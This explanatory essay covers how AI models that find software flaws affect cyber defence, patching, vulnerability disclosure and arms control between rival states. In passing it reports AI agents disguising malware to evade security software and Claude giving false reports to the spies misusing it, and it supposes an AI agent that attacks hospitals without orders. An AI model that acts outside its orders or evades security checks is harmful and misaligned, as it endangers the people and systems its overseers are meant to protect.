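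GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model without lasting safeguards will match Astra's cyber abilities between January and April 2027. The gap could grow if chip controls slow the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models, or if those companies keep their strongest models private. A government that wanted to keep a capability for itself would also have reason to stop them from publishing it.

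Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, can narrow the gap. The developer still needs chips but saves much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. Chinese officials reject American accusations of this kind. Most of the evidence is in the American companies' account records, which outsiders cannot examine, and these companies compete with the ones they accuse. Similar answers from two models prove little by themselves, since chatbot-written text is now all over the internet.

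If the accusation is right, it is a stronger reason to watch for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions than to ban foreigners. Asking users about their citizenship would not stop a laboratory willing to open thousands of accounts under false names. Safeguards may do more, because a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier no exploits to train on.

Criminals benefit from all this. They don't train frontier models, so a shortage of chips in China hardly affects them, and they can wait until a model is available to download or steal an account. Export controls can give everyone else some months in which fewer people have the most dangerous abilities, which is valuable if defenders use the time to find and patch flaws. Oddly, the June order took those same months away from defenders in allied countries. Chatham House experts doubt that restrictions can fully prevent the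 spread of models or chips, and say that holding a model back just before its release does not slow the development of the next one.

### A lead and its price

The delay also has a diplomatic use for the US government. If Treasury Secretary Bessent is right that China is talking only because it is behind, chip controls preserve the lead that makes China willing to negotiate. The November rule, which BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and ordered, would then strengthen the US negotiating position.

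The controls could instead convince Beijing that the talks are part of the same campaign. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) recalls that when the first chip rules came out in 2022, some think-tank commentators described them as "choking off" China's access to advanced AI and as a new version of Cold War containment. A Chinese official who believes that will suspect that any limit on dangerous models is another way to keep China behind. He could also point to reports, repeated by Chatham House, that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. The November rule came out in the same week as a friendly meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping at the APEC summit, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the rule was one of several things that could strain relations.

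Both effects could be real, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which is stronger. But a lead helps in negotiations only if the country that holds it might trade part of it. The November rule bases licence requirements on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it wants, so a Chinese laboratory with excellent safeguards needs the same licence as a careless one. Officials could reward good safeguards when they review applications, but they have not announced that they will. Bessent's September proposal for an alert system did not include chip controls. When Trump offered to relax the limits on the H200, he wanted a share of Nvidia's revenue in return and did not ask China for any commitment on AI safety.

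## What can investment in cyber defence achieve, and can it stand in for rules?

Holding back a dangerous model for a few months helps only if defenders use the time. A software company can find and fix flaws in its own products without approval from Washington or Beijing. Whether this could make up for weak or missing rules depends on how much AI helps defenders compared with attackers, and on how quickly people install the fixes.

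### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For cyberattacks, they modelled the search for zero-days. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The defender deals with everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

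usable zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If the system has 100 flaws and both sides always work equally hard, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Past the halfway point, most of the attacker's discoveries are worthless because the defender has already found the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line that a larger one can close.

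AI tools that make it easier for everyone to search for flaws move both attackers and defenders down the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect could favour either side. For example, if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

The model assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that a flaw stops being useful as soon as the defender finds it. Its good outcome for defenders depends heavily on the second assumption, which in practice requires them to repair the flaws they find. If defenders fix only 12 per cent of those flaws before attackers use them, the attacker still has 88 when both sides have found all 100, and more searching by both sides helps the attacker at every level of effort. Open-source projects had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported by Anthropic by November 2026, though that share should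 rise as they work through the reports.

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, puts more weight on how well organisations manage their technology. She argues that most defences have failed because of poor management, and that attackers look strong largely because their goals are simpler. The balance between offence and defence also varies by operation. Stealing files is cheap, but sabotaging a machine requires knowledge that engineers often don't write down.

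Her main example is Stuxnet, the malware the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. She estimates that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months and probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, largely because they had to spy on the plant to learn how it worked. AI may have reduced the cost of such work since she wrote, as one model has now completed a practice attack on industrial controls, although a practice range does not include the private habits of a particular plant's engineers.

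Slayton's argument about management fits the British finding that recent AI-assisted attackers exploited old weaknesses. It also limits how far Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, points out that the result assumes companies will invest in defence; if they spend nothing, they lose ground to attackers who spend something.

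Maschmeyer (2026) is more optimistic in *Deception and Detection*, arguing that attackers depend on creative deception, which is hard for AI models, while defenders depend on recognising patterns, which models do well. Recorded attacks only partly support his argument. Claude's false reports hampered the spies who used it in 2025, but a Russian group's AI agents later disguised malicious programs to evade security software.

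Scholars do not agree on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says the question is probably not very useful, because governments should push the balance towards defence wherever it now lies. That is sensible advice for choosing what to fund, but a government deciding whether it can do without rules still needs to know how much danger would remain after the investment.

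### One hospital and one patch

Defenders can lose time between the release of a patch and its installation. Suppose a software company publishes a patch on day 0. Attackers compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and have a working exploit by day 2. A hospital installs the patch on day 30, because its staff must first check that it does not disrupt medical equipment. If no attacker knew of the flaw beforehand, attackers have 28 days to use it against the hospital.

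| Case | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Day 2 | Day 30 | 28 |
| Slower attackers | Day 10 | Day 30 | 20 |
| Hospital takes two weeks | Day 2 | Day 14 | 12 |
| Hospital takes one week | Day 2 | Day 7 | 5 |
| Hospital installs the next day | Day 2 | Day 1 | 0 |

If AI cut the time attackers needed to build an exploit from ten days to two, it left the hospital exposed for eight more days. An instant exploit would add only two days to that. The hospital could cut its exposure by 23 days if it installed the patch within a week instead of after 30 days.

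Finding more flaws can increase exposure for organisations that are slow to install patches. Suppose the software company uses AI to find and patch ten extra flaws in a year, and attackers turn every patch into an exploit. A hospital that takes 30 days to install each patch is exposed for 280 extra days, counting each flaw separately. If the company had left those flaws alone, attackers might still have found some of them. If each flaw had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered during the year, and then stayed open for half a year on average, the expected exposure would be about nine days per flaw, or roughly 90 days for all ten.

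On these assumptions, the extra patches make the slow hospital less safe in the first year. They make a hospital that installs them within a week safer, since its total exposure is 50 days. The break-even point is installation on day 11. If attackers have good AI tools of their own, and so a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw, ten hidden flaws would mean about 910 days of exposure, and even the slow hospital would be safer with the patches. Faster installation helps in every case, and finding flaws becomes more valuable as attackers get better at finding them.

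The example overstates the danger of publishing patches, because attackers ignore most of them and an installed patch keeps protecting the hospital for years. It also leaves out the risk of installing updates too quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test updates first, but they need other protection while they do. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, for example, can stop some intruders whether or not a particular patch has been installed.

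### DARPA's competition

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, explains that teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they knew what there was to find.

In the final round, the seven teams' systems analysed 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. An earlier DARPA announcement gave higher success rates of 86 per cent for finding flaws and 68 per cent for patching them, which are consistent with a total of 63 flaws instead of 70. On either count, the systems patched about four in five of the flaws they found.

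The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the American health research agency that helped run the contest, reports that the systems produced 11 patches for real flaws. All 11 were for Java programs and none were for C, the language of much of the older software in operating systems and industrial equipment.

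A successful task cost about $152 on average. A task could involve demonstrating a flaw, patching one, assessing a bug report, or a combination of these. The figure covers computing and the use of language models. It excludes the years the teams spent building their systems and the work of getting a patch accepted, which the contest did not require for planted flaws.

DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to work with maintainers on fixing important open-source software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports. If DARPA paid out the whole sum, it spent about $17,000 per flaw. The gap between $152 and $17,000 gives some idea of how much working with real projects adds to the cost, although prize money isn't the same as cost.

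### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. In the first month, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

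Anthropic separately scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs there have been much slower. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which covers all its Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
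|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of all possible flaws | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The number reported in November includes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers without the usual outside check. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched as soon as the maintainer releases a fix, so the flaw may still be present on many computers.

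When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The share was 99.6 per cent in May and 98.3 per cent by November. But these percentages include possible flaws that no person had yet examined. Of the flaws that maintainers had heard about, 88 per cent were still unpatched, which is a fairer measure of progress on repairs.

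Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, reports even fewer repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found that Anthropic's detailed public ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard on the same site gave 629. His own count suggests that the ledger is incomplete, since he has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the mismatch. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release.

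The quality of the reports is also uncertain. Outside reviewers confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they examined. But of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used data-transfer program, its maintainers decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. Those reports came from Anthropic's newer scanning service, which leaves the checking to maintainers. An earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

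Attackers appear to have used only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Another explanation is that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, which would mean the programme worked. The thousands of flaws that remain secret don't provide evidence for either explanation.

Anthropic's ledger also listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates in November, up from two in September. VulnCheck attributes the increase to the long wait before reporting, which gives other people time to find the same flaws. If so, researchers with similar tools are finding many of the same flaws, and attackers with such tools probably will too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, such overlap helps defenders, provided they patch what they find.

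### Why companies repair faster than volunteers

Companies fixing their own code have moved much faster than the volunteers. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Their paid programmers knew the code and could change it without consulting outsiders. A volunteer has to check whether an unexpected report is right, write a fix that doesn't break anything, and release it, often after a day's work at another job. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

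Google's tools have smaller public totals than Glasswing. Its Big Sleep agent found its first zero-day in real software in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers knew about and were preparing to use. A second Google tool, CodeMender, also writes fixes, and by October 2025 it had contributed 72 of them to open-source projects in six months. Glasswing has found many more flaws than that, but all 72 of CodeMender's contributions were fixes that users could install.

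TechInformed reports that OpenAI launched Aardvark, a tool for automating security work, in late 2025. OpenAI's test results for Daybreak Blue, its trusted-access programme, measure how often the model helps, not how many flaws the programme's members have found or repaired.

### Where money is short

Software maintained by volunteers is the clearest case of underfunded cyber defence. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed exposed passwords and encryption keys across much of the web. The flaw was in OpenSSL, free software that secured a large share of the world's websites. Its developers had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Companies have since given more to such projects, but very large businesses may still rely on a project that depends on a few people.

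Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits pay for using an AI model, which can help to find flaws and write patches, but they do not pay maintainers. If the main shortage is of people who can judge and release fixes, funding wages might do more good than further scanning. Under its policy on *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic now aims to pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, which eases the strain on them but does not increase their number.

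Hospitals have many uses for their money besides security. In 2024 the Biden administration proposed $800 million to help hospitals with few resources meet basic security standards, but Congress did not provide it. That same year, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, cost its owner about $3 billion. Losses from an attack can be much larger than the sums governments hesitate to spend on defence, although the grant would not necessarily have prevented this attack, since Change Healthcare belonged to one of the richest companies in American health care.

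Small utilities are worse off. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of which serve a few thousand people and employ no security specialist. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic legal requirements to assess risks and plan for emergencies. A federal grant programme created in 2021 offered state and local governments $1 billion for cybersecurity over four years. If that money had all gone to water systems and been split evenly, each would have received about $5,000 a year.

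Their equipment is also hard to patch. A pump controller may run for 20 years or more, long after its maker has stopped issuing patches, and installing a patch may require the operator to stop the pump. If AI finds another flaw in a controller that no longer receives patches, the owner can only isolate or replace it. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to provide security fixes, normally for at least five years. That will help with new products but not with controllers installed decades ago.

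Public agencies could share expertise that small organisations can't afford. America's civilian cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps hospitals and water companies, and had a budget of about $3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The Trump administration then asked Congress to cut it by nearly $500 million, and about a third of the agency's staff left during 2025. The Pentagon had asked for about $14.5 billion for cyber activities in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly five times CISA's budget, which included money for defending military networks and preparing attacks.

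### Why defence suits rivals

Countries can improve their cyber defences without an agreement with their rivals. If the United States and China both promised not to attack each other's hospitals, each would have to trust the other or find a way to check. But a hospital that patches its computers is safer whatever either government decides, and the patch also helps protect it against an AI agent that attacks without orders.

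Some defensive work also protects a country's rival. Chinese and American banks run much of the same open-source software, so a fix that an American company pays for can protect both. A government may dislike helping its rival's banks, but it can't easily restrict the fix to its own citizens once the code is public.

Defending networks at home also alarms other governments less than preparing to attack. Slayton observes that defence and attack require much the same skills, and that a country can practise by attacking its own systems under controlled conditions. This lets it keep the ability to respond without breaking into foreign networks to train. The benefit disappears if a government enters a rival's network to watch for coming attacks, because the rival cannot tell this from preparation for an attack.

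There is also a theoretical reason to make defence much stronger rather than slightly stronger. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because neither needs many weapons to stay safe. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any war is large. If attack starts with a strong advantage, a small improvement in defence could therefore leave both states worse off. The model concerns wars between states and may fit espionage poorly, because spies routinely break into networks without starting a war.

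### Flaws that states keep

Governments want to keep their own networks safe, but they also want to read their rivals' email. A zero-day in a widely used program helps them spy only while it stays unpatched, so intelligence services have a reason to keep some flaws secret from the companies that could fix them.

The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, law enforcement, defence and civilian departments. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for spying or police work. The rules favour disclosure, but they let the government keep a flaw secret if it judges that the benefits outweigh the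 risks. They also allow exceptions, such as when the government has agreed with a seller not to reveal what it bought.

The public learns little about the results. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had withheld in earlier years, but it did not say how many it was still withholding. Anthropic alone has reported more than 5,000 flaws in about a year. If government agencies began finding flaws at that rate, a board that debates each one could not keep up.

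The danger of keeping a software flaw secret became clear in 2017. The National Security Agency (NSA) had built EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, and somebody stole it. Microsoft released a patch in March, the thieves published the exploit in April, and in May North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The trusts had had 59 days to install the patch, so slow patching caused some of the damage. But the NSA's secrecy had delayed the patch, and its failure to guard the exploit gave criminals and a hostile state a weapon they might not have built themselves.

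China's rules let its government learn of many security flaws earlier. Since September 2021, companies that make network products sold in China have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. Researchers who find a flaw generally may not publish the details before a patch exists, or share them with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Outside researchers have found that information from this system reaches the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency.

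Chinese officials can defend the rule as a way to warn important users quickly. The EU also requires manufacturers to report flaws to public authorities within 24 hours, but only if attackers are already exploiting them. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that nobody is exploiting, which a spy agency would most want to have first. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months after one of the company's engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a very common piece of software, and told its foreign maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

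AI could push governments either to disclose the software flaws they find or to keep them secret. Governments have more reason to disclose a flaw if several parties are likely to find it within weeks, because secrecy would then protect a spying operation only briefly and leave the country's own hospitals open to attack by the next finder. But an intelligence service that can find new flaws easily might build a larger stock and replace each one as it is patched. An agreement on disclosure would not help much, because neither side could check what the other had kept.

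Private defenders have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and Anthropic had sent 1,862 of them to maintainers after that review. Some of the others may have reached maintainers by other routes, but the company acknowledges that it has many confirmed flaws it lacks the capacity to report. Anyone who stole that list would have a large number of flaws to exploit, and a Chinese official cannot confirm that the NSA has no access to it.

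### What defence cannot replace

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic sees cybersecurity as a race and wants defenders to get AI tools first, because attackers can use the same ones. Defenders get that head start only because companies restrict who can use their best models, so defensive programmes depend on access rules. The head start is also short, since open-weight models may catch up within seven months. In that time, Glasswing's scans of open-source software led to patches for only about one in eight reported flaws.

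Anthropic has tried to separate the benefit from the risk by giving Claude Security customers the results of a Mythos 5 scan without control of the model. An intruder with a stolen account therefore cannot direct the model freely, but could still use a list of unpatched flaws.

Very good defence could also make a government bolder. A leader who believes that the country's power grid would survive retaliation has less to fear from attacking another country's. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because of a similar worry that a well-protected country might be tempted to strike first. The argument is weaker for computer networks. No large country can be confident that all its utilities are secure, and protecting hospitals does little to help a government launch an attack. Nobody has shown that better patching has made any state more aggressive,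 so the possibility is a poor reason to leave hospitals exposed.

Software patches don't protect against pathogens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One reason, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed, so defenders could lose even with better AI than the attacker.

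Biological defences also take much longer to reach people. In January 2020 the drug company Moderna finalised the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after eleven months of trials and preparation for manufacturing, and most of the world's population had to wait longer. A country that vaccinates its people within a year may be doing well, even though 30 days is slow for a hospital to install a software patch. Faster vaccine production, better ventilation and stocks of protective equipment would shorten the period of danger or reduce the harm. Until they can do so within days, countries need controls on pathogens and synthetic DNA to provide protection that cyber defence can't.

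## Why do nuclear-armed rivals so seldom accept limits?

A government can patch its hospitals' computers on its own, but it needs an agreement to limit a rival's weapons. Rivals rarely reach one, even though, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they could in principle negotiate the outcome an arms race would produce and avoid its cost. The savings could be large, since the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016.

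### Fear and haste

The security dilemma is part of the explanation. A state that arms for its own protection makes its neighbour less safe, so the neighbour arms too, and both end up poorer and no safer. This can happen even if neither wants a war. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. AI models that find software flaws fit that description, since they serve both attack and defence.

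Competition also rewards haste. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus care, wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, disaster follows, which every team values at 0.

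A team values its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the level of care that serves it best, given what the others choose. If there are n teams and none of them knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, that level is:

care = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

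Here μ is the range over which the teams' skill can vary. The larger it is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team gains by cutting corners. With μ set at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
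| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, less obviously, how much they know about each other's progress. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and it cuts more when the rival is closer. If that is right, the narrow gap between the best American and Chinese models is itself a danger.

The model is greatly simplified, with one race, one prize, and no way for teams to check each other's precautions or agree to slow down. Real developers sometimes slow down on their own, as OpenAI briefly did in August 2026. The disasters in the model are accidents, but protecting an AI system from theft and testing it for misuse also take time, so a team in a hurry has the same reason to skimp on them.

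### A game with inspectors

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when two rivals could agree to stop racing. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If one state secretly breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't catch it in time, the cheater gets 5 and the rival gets 0. If the rival does catch it in time, the agreement collapses and both get 1.

If d is the probability of detection, the average payoff from cheating is:

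5 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 5 − 4d

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating stops being attractive once d, the chance of catching a violation in time, reaches 0.5. At that point, even a government that expects the worst of its rival can sign.

Inspectors can raise the chance of detection, but they also see secrets unrelated to the agreement. Suppose each side loses s points when these are exposed. A side now scores 3 − s by signing and 1 by refusing, so neither will sign if s is more than 2. A side that cheats must also let the inspectors in and loses the same s points, so the necessary detection rate stays at 0.5. The table applies the game to some possible agreements, again with invented figures.

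| Agreement | d | s | Keeping it pays | Cheating pays | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, watched by spies | 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Mobile missiles, watched by satellite | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 3.8 | No, cheating pays |
| Mobile missiles, limited inspections | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Yes |
| AI models, limited inspections | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 2.4 | No, cheating pays |
| AI models, full access | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.7 | No, refusing pays 1 |

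An agreement that allowed full access to the AI laboratories would keep both sides from cheating, but neither would sign it. So they race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare mainly because a deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other. The inspected state fears that its rival would do so. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

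By 1996, five years after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

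Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships. These took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. The same governments reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it did not want France to find out how poorly equipped Britain was to protect it as promised.

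Another explanation is political. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can work out how to enforce it, and today they do not seem to be. Coe and Vaynman answer this kind of argument by saying that even bitter enemies would rather keep the same balance of power at lower cost. Their reply is persuasive when both sides expect the race to end roughly where it began, but less so when one side expects to win, because racing is then worth more to that side than the 1 point in the game.

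Inspecting an AI laboratory could be riskier than inspecting a missile factory. To learn whether a company is training a forbidden model, an inspector might ask for its code, its training data and details of what the model is meant to do. These are trade secrets, and also military secrets if the customer is an army. A dishonest inspector could also steal the model itself by copying its parameters, whereas a missile can't be copied this way.

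### When the weapon looks like a civilian product

How much a state must reveal to inspectors depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined whether observers can tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors need closer access to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

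| | Few uses | Used everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaties with several ways of checking | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on spying or limited access |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern space systems: almost no treaties |

States can tolerate nuclear inspections because an inspector at a power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, whereas an inspector at a drone factory might learn how the country makes many other things. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table the "dead zone". They extend the argument to AI in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They consider an AI version of the International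 Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally flawed, because checking a general-purpose model would reveal too much about the economy and the armed forces.

They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A crewless warship needs no cabins or life support, so it could look like a self-steering cargo ship. If they are right, AI could undermine even those limits on conventional weapons that states can now check from a distance.

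The historical data are only indirect evidence about AI. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, and their later chapter treats AI as one of them. They noted that states gain little from mutual restraint over such technologies and so have few reasons to negotiate. The lack of treaties on electricity is therefore weak evidence of whether inspection problems would prevent a treaty on AI.

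Technologies can also move out of the dead zone or its neighbours. In 1964 the superpowers tried and failed to freeze their missile forces, when military missiles and space rockets looked much the same. By the 1970s they were putting their missiles in hardened underground silos in remote places, while space rockets still stood above ground. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make the later treaties possible. Coe and Vaynman give more credit to better spy satellites. The two changes probably worked together, since a photograph of a rocket is little help if the rocket could be for either purpose.

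### What happened to nuclear limits

The first attempt to limit nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

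The Soviet Union objected partly because it feared inspections, since it was far more secretive than the United States. But the Baruch Plan would also have required the Soviets to stop while they were behind and the United States kept its lead, at least for a time. In the game, restraint is worth the same 3 points to both sides, but it probably wasn't worth that much to Stalin. A freeze on AI would put China in a similar position today.

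Later treaties tried to do less, and several held for decades.

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Distant sensors | Still in force |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Later agreements replaced it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
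| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Long-range warheads and launchers ready for use | Satellites and inspectors | Expired in February 2026 |

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because sensors could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union, which suspected spying, would accept no more than three. The parties banned the tests they could detect from a distance and continued testing underground.

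The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the security risks of inspection. The treaty covered missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. American negotiators first demanded inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories on those terms. They eventually proposed permanent access to a single Soviet production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

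But detection does not guarantee compliance. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. American intelligence had apparently detected the violation, but years of complaints did not end it. In the game, a cheat who is caught loses 2 points, but a government that no longer values the treaty loses nothing by being caught.

New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, ended for reasons that had little to do with technology. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes "a collective sigh of relief" when the two governments extended it in 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023 (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*). President Vladimir Putin complained that Americans wanted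 to inspect bases that Ukraine was attacking with Western help. His complaint may have been a pretext, but it also expresses the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe.

The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries. With no successor to New START, either country could now load more warheads onto its missiles with less chance that the other would notice.

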